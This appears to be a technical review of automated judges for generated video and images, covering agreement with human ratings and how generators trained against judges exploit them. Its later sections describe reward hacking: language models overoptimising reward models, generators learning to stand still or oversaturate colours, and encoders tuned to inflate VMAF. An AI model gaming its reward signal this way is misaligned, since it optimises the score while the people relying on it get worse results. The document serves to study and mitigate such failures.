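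Averaging explains how the same judge can produce a perfect ranking. Suppose a judge favours the better of two generators on only 63% of prompts. If its errors are independent, it will favour the better generator over 50 prompts as a whole about 97% of the time. This is why agreement on the average ranking of generators (*model-level agreement*) is usually much higher than agreement on individual videos (*clip-level agreement*).

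The judge's variation between runs also averages out. Its grades for the same video on the same dimension correlated at only 0.76 between the two runs and differed by 0.44 points on average, yet no generator's overall average moved by more than 0.053 points. But a consistent bias doesn't average out. If a judge always prefers saturated colour, adding prompts will only make a wrong ranking more certain.

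### The comparison with VBench

VBench did worse than the VLM judge. Its Spearman correlation was 0.60, and it ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of generators correctly. Its largest error was ranking Hunyuan second, when people had ranked it fifth.

*WorldJen* faults VBench for compressed scores. On three of VBench's dimensions, the gap between the highest and lowest of six generators was only 0.031 (subject consistency), 0.019 (background consistency) and 0.018 (motion smoothness), on scales from 0 to 1. Gaps this small make a ranking fragile if scores vary by similar amounts from prompt to prompt. But a narrow range is not necessarily a fault, because a precise judge can separate close values, and a judge can widen its range just by exaggerating differences. Resampling the prompts would show how stable VBench's ranking is, but *WorldJen* reports no such test.

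Compression can't be the whole explanation either, because VBench's measure of how much movement a video contains had a wider range, 0.12, yet gave its lowest scores to Veo and Kling, the two generators people liked best. These raters evidently did not think more movement made a video better.

The two judges also measured different things. Annotators were told to decide on "prompt-faithfulness, not visual polish". The VLM judge's questions came from the prompts, whereas the VBench dimensions in the comparison measure consistency, movement, looks and human anatomy. When the team fitted its weights to the human votes, matching the prompt got by far the largest weight, 0.26 out of a total of 1. The result is therefore good evidence that this VBench score is a poor substitute for asking people which video follows the prompt, but weaker evidence about VBench as a measure of visual quality, because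 nobody voted on that separately.

### Which statistic for which use

A team that only wants to **rank generators** can rely on model-level agreement, as long as the test includes generators that are close in quality. It should report how many pairs of generators the judge orders correctly, grouped by how far apart people rated them, and resample the prompts to see how often the order changes. Spearman correlation becomes more useful as the number of generators grows. With six, swapping two neighbouring generators in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the correlation by 0.06, whether or not people could tell the two apart.

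**Filtering clips** requires accurate scores for individual videos, including the right scale. *WorldJen* also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, which produced the same ranking as Gemini on 20 prompts but graded about a point lower. If a filter keeps clips above 3.5, switching from Gemini to Claude would make it reject far more of them. RMSE on new clips, with the curve already fixed, measures such errors. Filtering also requires counting mistakes at the cut-off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips are bad, and the filter removes 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It keeps 720 good clips and 40 bad ones, so about 5% of the filtered set is still bad.

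**Training a generator** demands the most from a judge, which has to detect small differences between clips that the same generator made from the same prompt. Recognizing the generator or the difficulty of the prompt doesn't help with that, but it can raise an ordinary correlation. Suppose people and the judge both average 4.2 on landscapes and 2.5 on handshakes, and that clips within each group vary by about 0.3 points. Even if the judge ranks the clips within each group at random, its correlation with people across all the clips will be about 0.89. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so none of that agreement would help the generator improve.

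To measure agreement within prompts, which is the useful part, the analyst can subtract each prompt's average from both the human scores and the judge's before calculating the correlation. This requires several clips per prompt from the generator the team wants to train, whereas the small trial in the previous section had only one. The team should also report false rankings and false differentiations on these clips. False differentiations deserve more weight here than the ITU usually gives them, because GRPO magnifies small score differences when the clips are nearly equal.

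## Where benchmark scores and people have disagreed

The statistics in the previous section measure how much a judge and people disagree, but not why. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, collecting more ratings will not help if the judge measures something other than what people rated.

### Recognising a scene but missing the event

VBench's developers validated it in 2024 against people's preferences among videos from four text-to-video generators. For each dimension, they compared each generator's win rate in people's votes with its win rate on VBench's score. This tested only the ranking of whole generators, and four generators can be ordered in just 24 ways. Zhu and colleagues point out in *CodingVBench* (November 2026) that the validation also covered only videos generated directly as pixels.

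Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now also make videos. The agent writes a program that describes a scene, and a browser or graphics engine draws it as an animation. To test whether VBench's scores still match people's judgments on such videos, Zhu and colleagues collected three videos for each of 120 VBench prompts. Two were animations by the coding models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and one came from a pixel generator, MiniMax-H3. Three annotators watched all 360 videos in full and marked whether each one showed everything the prompt requested. Their votes settled 359 of the 360 cases.

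| Judge | Agreement with people | Completed animations rejected | Failed MiniMax-H3 videos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that accepts everything | 88.6% | 0% | 100% |
| VBench | 71.6% | 26.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, eight frames | 92.7% | 1.3% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight frames | 93.9% | 0% | 43.8% |

VBench did worse than a rule that accepts everything. Its action module checks whether the frames look like a named action, not whether the action happens. For the prompt "baby waking up", the animated video in which the baby woke and stretched scored 0, while the MiniMax-H3 video in which the baby stayed asleep scored 1. Noise in the human labels can't explain such errors, because the annotators agreed well about the MiniMax-H3 videos (chance-corrected agreement of 0.72).

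The errors also distorted the comparison between generators. According to the annotators, Astra completed 95.8% of its videos and Opus 96.6%, but VBench accepted 87.5% of Astra's videos and only 59.2% of Opus's. Opus drew with minimal geometric shapes more often than Astra (in 47% of videos, against 29%), so the gap in VBench's scores probably reflects drawing style.

VBench's aesthetic score was no more useful. The annotators also chose the better-looking video in each pair of an animation and a MiniMax-H3 video, and 239 of these pairs had aesthetic scores. The animation scored higher in 82% of the 99 pairs where people preferred MiniMax-H3, and in 82% of the other 140. The score therefore did not help predict whether people would prefer MiniMax-H3.

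The 71.6% probably makes VBench look worse than it would on ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues chose the prompts based on VBench's verdicts on two videos for each, one animation and one from MiniMax-H3. For half of the prompts, VBench had accepted only one of the two. People judged most of the videos complete, so many of those rejections were bound to be mistakes. Choosing prompts this way also widens the gap between VBench and the two vision-language models.

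Sol and Sonnet were far better at accepting completed animations, but across both kinds of video, Sol accepted 20 of the 41 videos that people had failed, and Sonnet accepted 22. Their agreement with people is high mainly because 318 of the 359 videos were complete.

Fréchet video distance has a similar weakness. Ge and colleagues showed that it responds more to what the frames contain than to how they change. Newer benchmarks rely on suites of metrics and VLM judges instead.

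### Changing one thing at a time

Agreement with people doesn't show what an automated judge responds to, because many features occur together in ordinary videos. A clip with an archer, a target and an arrow in flight usually also shows the arrow hitting the target, so a judge that only recognises archery will agree with people most of the time. A direct test is to remove the hit from the clip and change nothing else.

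With animations, a team can do this by editing the program. Zhu and colleagues took Astra animations that they had checked were complete and made 50 edited versions that each broke one requirement of the prompt. They made ten more that changed only the colours and left the task complete. The table shows how many pairs out of ten each judge got right. The judge had to accept the original in every pair, reject the edit if it broke a requirement, and accept it if it changed only the colours.

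| Edit | VBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor stays frozen | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| The object moves but misses its target | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| The camera pans across a frozen actor | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Left and right change places | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The event or camera move runs backwards | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the colours shift | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The test needs both kinds of edit, because a judge that accepts everything would match VBench's ten out of ten on colour shifts. That score alone doesn't show that VBench is robust.

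For left and right, Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to VBench's rule. It checks whether two objects are further apart horizontally than vertically,

|x₂ − x₁| > |y₂ − y₁|.

Swapping the objects changes the sign of x₂ − x₁ but not its size, so the rule gives the same result whether the airplane is on the left or the right of the train.

Another experiment shows why agreement with people can't replace this test. When Sol received only one frame from the middle of each video, it had no information about motion, yet its agreement fell only from 92.7% to 91.1%, because most of the videos were complete and a single frame rarely suggested otherwise. On the edited pairs, however, its correct answers fell from ten to none for events that ran backwards, and from nine to two for frozen actors.

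The two tests also rank the judges differently. Sonnet agreed with people slightly more often than Sol did, but it got 38 of the 50 broken versions right, while Sol got 45.

Edited pairs also have limits. With ten pairs per edit, a judge that gets every pair right could still have a true success rate of 72%. All the originals were animations by one model, so success on them may not carry over to other videos. Sol gave every broken version a lower score than its original but accepted 12 of the 32 failed MiniMax-H3 videos.

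A team without scene programs can still freeze, reverse or mirror clips from its own generator. People should then confirm that each edit breaks the prompt, because a reversed clip of a spinning wheel may still satisfy it.

### Videos that drop out of the average

Scores and people can also disagree because the average leaves out some videos. VBench's colour module scores a clip only if its detector finds the requested object. It left 66 of Opus's 423 colour videos unscored, and 98 of MiniMax-H3's 425. Zhu and colleagues had people check 15 unscored clips from each model. All 15 of Opus's animations showed the right object in the right colour, as did nine of the 15 MiniMax-H3 clips. The average therefore omitted successes from both models and some failures from MiniMax-H3.

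Failed programs cause a similar problem. Over the full set of 944 prompts, Astra's average score was 83.4 and MiniMax-H3's was 80.5, but Astra failed to deliver 391 of its 6,220 planned videos. If each missing video counts as zero, Astra drops to 77.3 and falls behind. Both rankings are legitimate, but the first measures only the quality of finished videos, while the second also penalizes failures to deliver. Raters who see only finished videos can check only the first ranking.

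Selecting clips before scoring can also hide failures. To measure flicker, VBench asks for a still picture and picks up to five motionless clips from 25 candidates per prompt. One coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 made a motionless clip in only 20 of its first 42 attempts. The agent's overall score was 81.5 with 25 candidates per prompt but 72.0 with five.

### Judges that receive only part of the video

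Many generators now produce sound as well as pictures, but most automated metrics assess only one aspect of the result. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, tested seven such metrics on 1,150 pairs of clips. The clips in each pair were made from the same prompt, and people had chosen the better one. Individually, the metrics matched people's choices 50% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A clip can be perfectly synchronised and still show the wrong event, or look good while its sound clashes with the mood.

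The pairs came in three groups. In the first, one generator was clearly better than the other. In the second, both clips came from the same generator. The third compared commercial generators that were not in the training data of the team's own judge, VA-Judger.

| Judge | Clear gap (400 pairs) | Same generator (250) | Unfamiliar generators (500) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign (picture quality) | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 54.3% |
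| Audiobox Aesthetics (sound quality) | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% |
| Javis Score (fit of sound and picture) | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of all seven metrics | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni, before training | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Combining the seven metrics helped mostly when the difference between the two videos was clear. On the 250 pairs from the same generator, no single metric was distinguishable from guessing, which would usually get between 44% and 56% of that many pairs right.

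Qwen3-Omni, the general model the team built VA-Judger from, receives the prompt, picture and sound together, but without further training it did no better than the average of the metrics. The metrics' partial view therefore explains only part of the gap, and most of VA-Judger's advantage must come from training, which included about 9,000 human choices.

The full results cover 32 metrics. One of them, the Audiobox Aesthetics score for sound production quality, matched people's choices on 64.3% of the clear-gap pairs but only 36.2% of the pairs from unfamiliar generators. Always choosing the lower-scoring clip in the unfamiliar pairs would have matched people 63.8% of the time. Perhaps the commercial generators with the cleanest sound were not the ones people liked best overall.

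CLAP, a metric of how well the sound matches the prompt, shows the reverse pattern. It was close to chance on the first two groups but reached 66.2% on the third, the unfamiliar generators. That is slightly above VA-Judger's 63.4%, though the difference is within the margin of error. VA-Judger's advantage is that it did reasonably well on all three groups, while a team would have needed to collect human votes to know that CLAP would suit the third.

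Huang and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, so the maximum score a judge could reach is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from two pilot studies of 200 pairs each, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the annotators on 80% of clear-gap pairs and 60% of same-generator pairs. The 80% result suggests that VA-Judger's 76.3% is a little below the maximum. On same-generator pairs, the maximum is probably at least 66%, because VA-Judger reached that score. If the maximum there is close to the 67% to 79% estimated for *WorldJen*, rater noise may explain many of VA-Judger's errors on these pairs.

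### Mistakes that VLM judges share

Several 2026 studies of generated images suggest that agreement between VLM judges is weak evidence that they are right, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked three people and three VLM judges which of two images expressed a cultural value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. Over 60 pairs, the judges agreed with one another 74% of the time and the people agreed with one another 54% of the time. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on only 38% of pairs. Most of the disagreement between the groups involved ties. The people's majority called 30 pairs about the same, while the judges' majority did so for only five. When the people chose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The strength of a cultural value is a vaguer question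 than picture quality, so the exact figures may not apply to video, but a tendency to call few ties would matter wherever two clips are equally good.

*V2V-Bench* (Liu, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for edited video, reports a similar pattern. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.94 with each other, but at only 0.74 and 0.71 with human ratings. Some of that gap is expected, because noise in human ratings lowers a judge's correlation with people but not with another judge.

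Shared errors can also bias a comparison between two methods. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares images from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with images from the same generator before that training, each picked by a VLM as the best of 16. People checked the images, and then three other VLM judges did. All three judges, including one from a different model family, passed far more of the wrong images from the best-of-16 group, so all three gave a smaller gap between the methods than people did. One possible reason is that a VLM had chosen those images, which would favour mistakes that VLMs overlook.

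Agreement can still be a useful filter if it targets the judge's actual weakness. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested a small judge that picked the first image it received 49% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. Changing the order of the images altered its choice on 60% of 300 prompts. The choices that stayed the same after reordering were much better than random, whereas requiring a weaker second judge to agree kept the wrong ones. A larger judge had almost no such bias, and the same filter mostly discarded its good decisions.

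Automated judges are also often weak at scoring visual defects. In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three annotators and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored images from 14 generators on four criteria. On defects such as garbled text and extra limbs, Gemini's rank correlation with people was 0.59, compared with 0.64 between people. It was also too lenient by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Gemini agreed with people better than they agreed with one another on the other three criteria and on the overall score (0.72 against 0.68), so a team that checked only the overall score would miss the weakness.

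Scoring criteria separately helps only if the judge evaluates them separately. *VisionQ* (2026) tested judges on figures from computer vision papers. Each question named a criterion, and the correct answer was the method that the papers' authors had said was better. The best judge was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. But judges kept most of that accuracy when asked only which result was better overall. A VLM judge's separate scores for motion and appearance may therefore largely reflect a single overall preference.

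### Benchmarks that match people closely

Some benchmarks report much better agreement. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* tests generators on visual puzzles, most of which have a single right answer, and scores the videos with a separate rule for each task. In one puzzle, a dot must collect a key in a maze and then reach the door of the same colour. The rule gives 30% of the score for moving through the maze, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the right door and 10% for doing these steps in the right order.

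People compared videos from nine generators in pairs. The generators' win rates in these comparisons had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with their win rates under the suite's scoring rules, both for the kinds of task in the suite's training data and for new kinds. The scenes are simple and the answers clear, so people were probably judging nearly the same thing that the rules measure.

This design can show that a benchmark separates generators of very different ability, and the suite's published overall scores do run from 0.27 to 0.69. It says less about close competitors. Suppose the benchmark swapped first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth. The squared rank differences would add up to 8, and

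ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (9 × 80) = 0.93.

A correlation above 0.9 is therefore possible even if the benchmark gets four pairs of neighbours the wrong way round.

*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 25 generators with RBench, a benchmark for videos of robots, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with human evaluations. If the comparison with people included all 25, that correlation would correspond to a typical error of two places in the ranking, which is small enough to distinguish the leaders from the middle but not first place from second.

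RBench relies largely on VLM judges, so the weaknesses described above do not rule out a good ranking. Its judges answer questions about specific faults, such as a gripper passing through an object, an object moving before anything touches it, or a missing step in the task. A separate formula measures how much the robot moves and discounts camera movement. A pan across a motionless robot should therefore earn little credit, whereas VBench accepted almost all the equivalent edits in *CodingVBench*.

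*V2V-Bench* has a correlation with people of 0.69 across all eleven dimensions and 0.91 on a core set of six, which its developers designed for video editing and which includes keeping the source video's motion and layout. Four of the other five dimensions come from VBench, and the generators hardly differed on some of these. In a larger test, the generators' scores for aesthetic quality were 0.498, 0.498 and 0.493. The core set is sensible, but a team that uses the full benchmark should expect the lower correlation.

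Both figures are based on only three generators, three annotators, and ten editing tasks on each of four source videos. Without ties, two rankings of three generators can only have a Spearman correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so both figures must combine scores from several dimensions or clips. A correlation pooled across dimensions can be high simply because human and benchmark scores are higher on the same dimensions, whichever generator made the video.

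Liu and colleagues also found that, on the core set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.90, almost exactly as well as the benchmark's own formulas did. On all eleven dimensions, both VLM judges did slightly better than the formulas.

Agreement about individual items is harder to achieve, but some image studies report it. *VIF-Bench* (2026) compared GPT-5 with people on 168 images and found a Pearson correlation of 0.78, nearly equal to the 0.80 between people. In *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests generated pictures of software screens, four experts scored 100 images from each of five generators, using the same criteria as the VLM judges. The experts' and judges' scores had a correlation of between 0.96 and 0.99 within each generator's images, so the agreement can't come from recognising which generator made an image. *GUI-GenBench* still cautions that a high correlation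 does not prove that judges detect every error.

*MDMR-Bench* (2026) breaks the assessment of an image into yes-or-no questions. Three VLM judges each matched the majority of five annotators on about 85% of 5,924 answers. Like the 88.6% in *CodingVBench*, that figure is best compared with the score of a program that always gives the more common answer.

In most of the successful designs, people and the judge answered narrow questions using the same criteria. The clearest failures involved a metric that measured something else, or a vague question about strength or overall preference. Clear questions may therefore matter as much as the choice of judge, although none of these studies varied the two separately.

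### Finding the cause of a new disagreement

Suppose a judge reached a correlation of 0.65 with people on its original test clips but only 0.30 on clips from a new generator. After confirming that both sides scored the same clips, the team can check possible causes in this order:

1. Start with rater noise, which costs only a calculation. If the new clips are similar in quality and each has five votes, the ceiling may be about 0.70. Noise then explains part of the fall but leaves a large gap. If the ceiling were 0.35, the team would need more votes before it could blame the judge.
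2. Check what the judge received. If new raters who get only the same input move towards the judge's scores, the first remedy to try is better input.
3. Check whether the judge and the raters had the same question. Have people answer the judge's exact question on about fifty disputed clips, including any faults it tells the judge to ignore. If they now agree with the judge, it may be accurate at a task the team doesn't need. Edited pairs then test whether the judge responds to the fault that matters.
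4. Look for saturation. If the order keeps changing when the team resamples the prompts, the judge can't separate these clips. If people's ratings are also bunched together, pair comparison may reveal differences that the ratings missed.
5. Test whether the new videos are unfamiliar to the judge. Mix clips from the old and new generators in one session, with the same raters and questions. If the judge's errors in points are much larger on the new clips, it needs ratings of such clips for retraining, or the team should limit its use to the older kind.

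The order matters because the early causes can look like the later ones. For example, the correlation can fall just because the new clips are similar to each other. A team that skipped to step 5 and compared only correlations could retrain a judge that had nothing wrong with it.

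## Using a judge as a training target

A blind trial measures how well a judge agrees with people on a fixed set of videos, but training against the judge produces new videos, which the judge tends to overrate. After a few hundred updates, the trial's stated scope may therefore no longer cover the videos being judged.

Suppose clips made from one prompt vary in true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at about 0.71, which would look respectable in a trial. But a clip that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better, and the other point is error. If the error comes from something the generator can reproduce, such as extra contrast, training raises the contrast along with the quality. As training goes on, real improvements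 become harder to find but contrast stays easy to add, so later gains in the score may be almost entirely error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the true gain followed the curve

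true gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and has vanished by d = α / β. To find the peak, a team needs the true score as well as the reward, and for video that means asking people.

### How sharpening raised Netflix's score

Video compression engineers have met a similar problem with VMAF, Netflix's full-reference judge. It compares a compressed video with its original and normally gives a score from 0 to 100. Developers of encoders, the programs that compress video, compete on this score and can tune their products to raise it.

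In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues looked for ways to raise VMAF scores without better compression. They sharpened four clips or changed their contrast, searching for settings that raised VMAF but hardly affected SSIM, an older measure of similarity. On one clip, a contrast change raised VMAF from 68 to 74 and lowered SSIM only from 0.88 to 0.86. According to Fora Soft, six points is about the smallest VMAF difference that most viewers notice. The team tested no viewers, so the study showed that VMAF was easy to raise, but not whether the clips looked better.

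A Netflix engineer, Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explained the cause. VMAF combines several simpler measures into one score, using a program trained on viewers' ratings. One of them, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats each patch of the processed picture as the original patch multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. For a single patch,

VIF = log₂(1 + g²E / (v + n)) / log₂(1 + E / n),

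where E is the amount of detail in the original, v is the noise that processing added, and n is the noise in the viewer's own vision. Compression removes detail, so g is below 1 and so is VIF. If someone raises the contrast by half, however, g is 1.5 and v is 0. With E / n = 15, VIF is then 5.12 / 4 = 1.28, as if the copy contained more information than the original. A second measure, which tracks how much detail survives, also rises above 1 when contrast increases.

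Netflix responded in July 2020 with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which caps g at 1 and limits the second measure similarly. The table gives Li's scores for one frame, without the usual maximum of 100.

| Frame | Original VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
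| Compressed in a mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from libaom, an encoder whose tuned mode processes the picture before compressing it. The tuned frame scores higher than the untouched source frame under the original VMAF, but lower than the normally compressed frame under NEG. The tuned mode's developers needed 37.91% less data for the same VMAF score when they processed the picture first, but only 4.69% less when they tuned the compression alone, according to results cited in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021). Much of the larger saving may therefore have come from the loophole.

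Ordinary validation would not have exposed it. Li tested both versions on two sets of compressed videos that viewers had rated, one from Netflix and one from VQEG, and the two versions' scores agreed with the ratings to about the same degree. Yet their scores for the frame with equalised contrast differ by 65 points. A judge's accuracy on normal videos is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on videos altered to raise their scores.

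### Attacks on the capped version

Siniukov and colleagues used a search program to adjust the processing for 618 videos. Their most effective contrast method raised the original VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. NEG was harder to raise. A combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of midtones, increased it by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most. The increase exceeded 5% on 15 of 22 videos, so the cap had reduced score inflation but not prevented it.

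The team also had 114 online participants compare six versions of each of six videos, including the original. The combination of sharpening and gamma correction ranked last, although it was the most effective at raising NEG. Participants preferred the original in 58.3% of its comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that the original and altered videos were mostly indistinguishable, but this understates the preference for the original. If every pair received the same number of votes, about 528 votes involved the original, and chance would very rarely produce a 58.3% preference in that many votes.

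Viewers did like one alteration, tone mapping, which redistributes brightness across the picture. They ranked it highest, and it also raised VMAF. NEG is designed not to count such an improvement. It measures how much of the original survives, which is suitable for comparing encoders but not for predicting which video people would rather watch.

*Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) reviews further attacks. In one experiment it describes, processing the images did not raise NEG on its own, but it did when combined with H.264 compression.

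In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of the judge, VMAF v1. It adds a measure of damage such as blockiness, to which the old version was less sensitive (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026, *VMAF v1*). The limit on enhancement is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*. The published attacks on NEG are older than v1, so they don't show how well v1 resists them. The old version is also still widely used. As of October 2026, according to Fora Soft, the popular video tool FFmpeg defaulted to the old v0.6.1 model, so sharpening may still raise a VMAF score reported without a model name.

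Developers of text-to-video judges can't copy Netflix's fix directly, because VMAF uses the original video to determine how much contrast is too much, and a text prompt doesn't provide that limit.

### A generator that learned to stand still

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured in detail what happens to a video generator trained against a fixed judge. Their judge is a *latent reward model*, which scores the generator's compressed numerical version of a video before a decoder turns it into pixels. Scoring at this stage saves a lot of computation. The team trained the judge on pairs of preferred and less-preferred videos, froze it, and used it to train Wan2.1, a small generator with 1.3 billion parameters. During this training, the generator also continued its ordinary training on real videos as an anchor against drift.

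| Updates | Reward | VBench motion | VBench imaging quality | VBench subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

VBench's motion score is the percentage of clips it classes as moving. With 72 test clips, a fall from 68.06 to 27.78 means the number of moving clips dropped from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because it measures how similar the subject looks from frame to frame, and a motionless subject looks the same in every frame. A team that watched only the reward and the consistency score would have seen steady improvement.

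Without the anchor, the failure happened much faster. The reward nearly reached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed a grid pattern by update 24, and had collapsed by update 100.

The judge's scores for real videos stayed near 0.55 throughout the anchored run, so they did not signal a problem. Its scores for generated videos rose from 0.666 to 0.781. The generated videos also became more alike. In the judge's internal features, the distance between neighbouring generated clips fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times the distance between neighbouring real clips. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator had moved into a region where the judge had no training examples and gave high scores to almost everything.

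No people rated these videos. The decline was measured only by automated metrics, and VBench's motion score is a doubtful stand-in for quality. In *WorldJen*, the two generators that people liked best had the lowest motion scores. Losing more than half the moving clips is probably damage, because many prompts ask for movement, but only human votes could show how much viewers minded. The paper's figures also vary, which makes the form of the failure less certain than the failure itself. In another of its tables, a frozen-reward run's motion score was almost unchanged after 500 updates, at 67.06, while its imaging quality had fallen to 60.01.

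This setting is also unusually exposed to this failure because the judge shares part of the generator's network and training follows the judge's gradient, which shows how to change the video to raise the score. A judge that only scores finished clips gives the generator much less information, so the same failure might take longer to appear.

### Judges with similar accuracy, different results

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *SoliReward* that a judge's agreement with people did not predict training results, so a team cannot simply choose the most accurate judge. Their annotators marked single videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility and on deformed subjects, and the researchers trained several reward models on these labels. They then used some of these models to train the generator HunyuanVideo with a form of GRPO.

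| Training data or method for the reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity after training | Motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before this training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail pairs only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Pass–fail pairs, and ties between two passes or two fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Pass–fail pairs, and ties between two passes | 78.3–78.5% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
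| The same, with a penalty for misclassifying single clips | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The reward models' accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, but the best model improves human fidelity more than twice as much as the worst. Lian and colleagues attribute this to how the models score good clips. A reward model trained only on pass–fail pairs learns to score passes above fails, but it can still score one pass far above another because of an irrelevant feature. GRPO then pushes the generator towards that feature. Including ties between passes in the training data teaches the reward model to give good clips similar scores.

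They explain the last row differently. The penalty reduced the average gap between passes and fails from 3.72 to 2.97, which they say left the judge less able to express fine differences. But the smaller gap can't be the whole reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave training unchanged. The penalty must also have changed the relative scores within groups.

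Automated judges also measured these results. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Human fidelity averages scores for anatomy, clothes and identity (whether a person looks the same throughout the clip). About four-fifths of the improvement between the second and fourth rows comes from identity, while anatomy hardly changed (0.915 against 0.916). A generator might raise its identity score by moving people less, and the study doesn't measure how much they moved.

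Su and colleagues found similar results. They built judges from different layers of the generator's network and counted how many updates each judge lasted before the share of moving clips fell below 30%. The most accurate judge, at 76.4%, lasted longest, at 850 updates, but a judge with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290 updates, fewer than the 420 for one with 68.2%. Accuracy is therefore somewhat useful as a first filter, but a team can learn more about a judge's weaknesses from a short training run.

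### Images that worsened as their scores rose

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure with still images when they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against two separate judges. When they used HPSv2, the score kept rising while the colours became heavily oversaturated, and quality began to collapse around step 160. When they used UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

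Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO magnifies small differences between scores. If seven of eight images score 3.00 and the eighth scores 3.01, the eighth's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 4.00. A slightly higher score for darker images can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. If eight images have a clear order, the winner's advantage is always 1.53, so no single image can dominate. But win rates still magnify small differences, because eight nearly identical images also get advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Random choices between them will roughly cancel out over many groups, but a judge that always prefers the darker image will still push the generator towards darker images.

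The experiments suggest that win rates help anyway. When the team converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, the drift towards dark images was much weaker, even though the judge was the same. A judge designed to compare pairs gave even better results. Scoring time rose moderately, from three seconds to seven per training step for groups of eight. The evidence that reward hacking decreased consists of example images, and the quality figures come from automated metrics. People checked the accuracy of the team's prompt-following benchmark, but did not vote on whether the trained generators' images looked better.

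Checking a generator with a judge kept out of training may not reveal the damage that training caused. Wang and colleagues scored the generators with three such judges, ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic score. All three rated both the oversaturated and the dark generator above the starting model. PickScore, for example, gave the starting model 22.42, the HPSv2-trained generator 22.62 and the UnifiedReward-trained one 22.88. Unless the team took these scores before the damage appeared, all three judges missed faults that are obvious in the example images.

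### How well the remedies work

**Refitting the judge** on the generator's current output is the most direct remedy, but it isn't enough alone. When Su and colleagues kept updating the judge without their other safeguards, the motion score rose to 89.67 and then fell to 19.44. With a higher learning rate, the score dropped from 70.83 to 16.67 in 50 updates.

Their full method, CoRe, repeats this cycle:

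1. The judge takes ten training steps while the generator stays fixed. It learns to score preferred real videos above both newly generated ones and less-preferred real ones. The second comparison keeps it from learning only to tell real from generated.
2. The generator takes one step while the judge stays fixed. Its target is the score of a real video that matches the same prompt, and it earns nothing for going higher.
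3. During that step, two further terms keep the generator close to real videos. One compares the judge's internal features for real and generated clips, and the other continues the generator's ordinary training.

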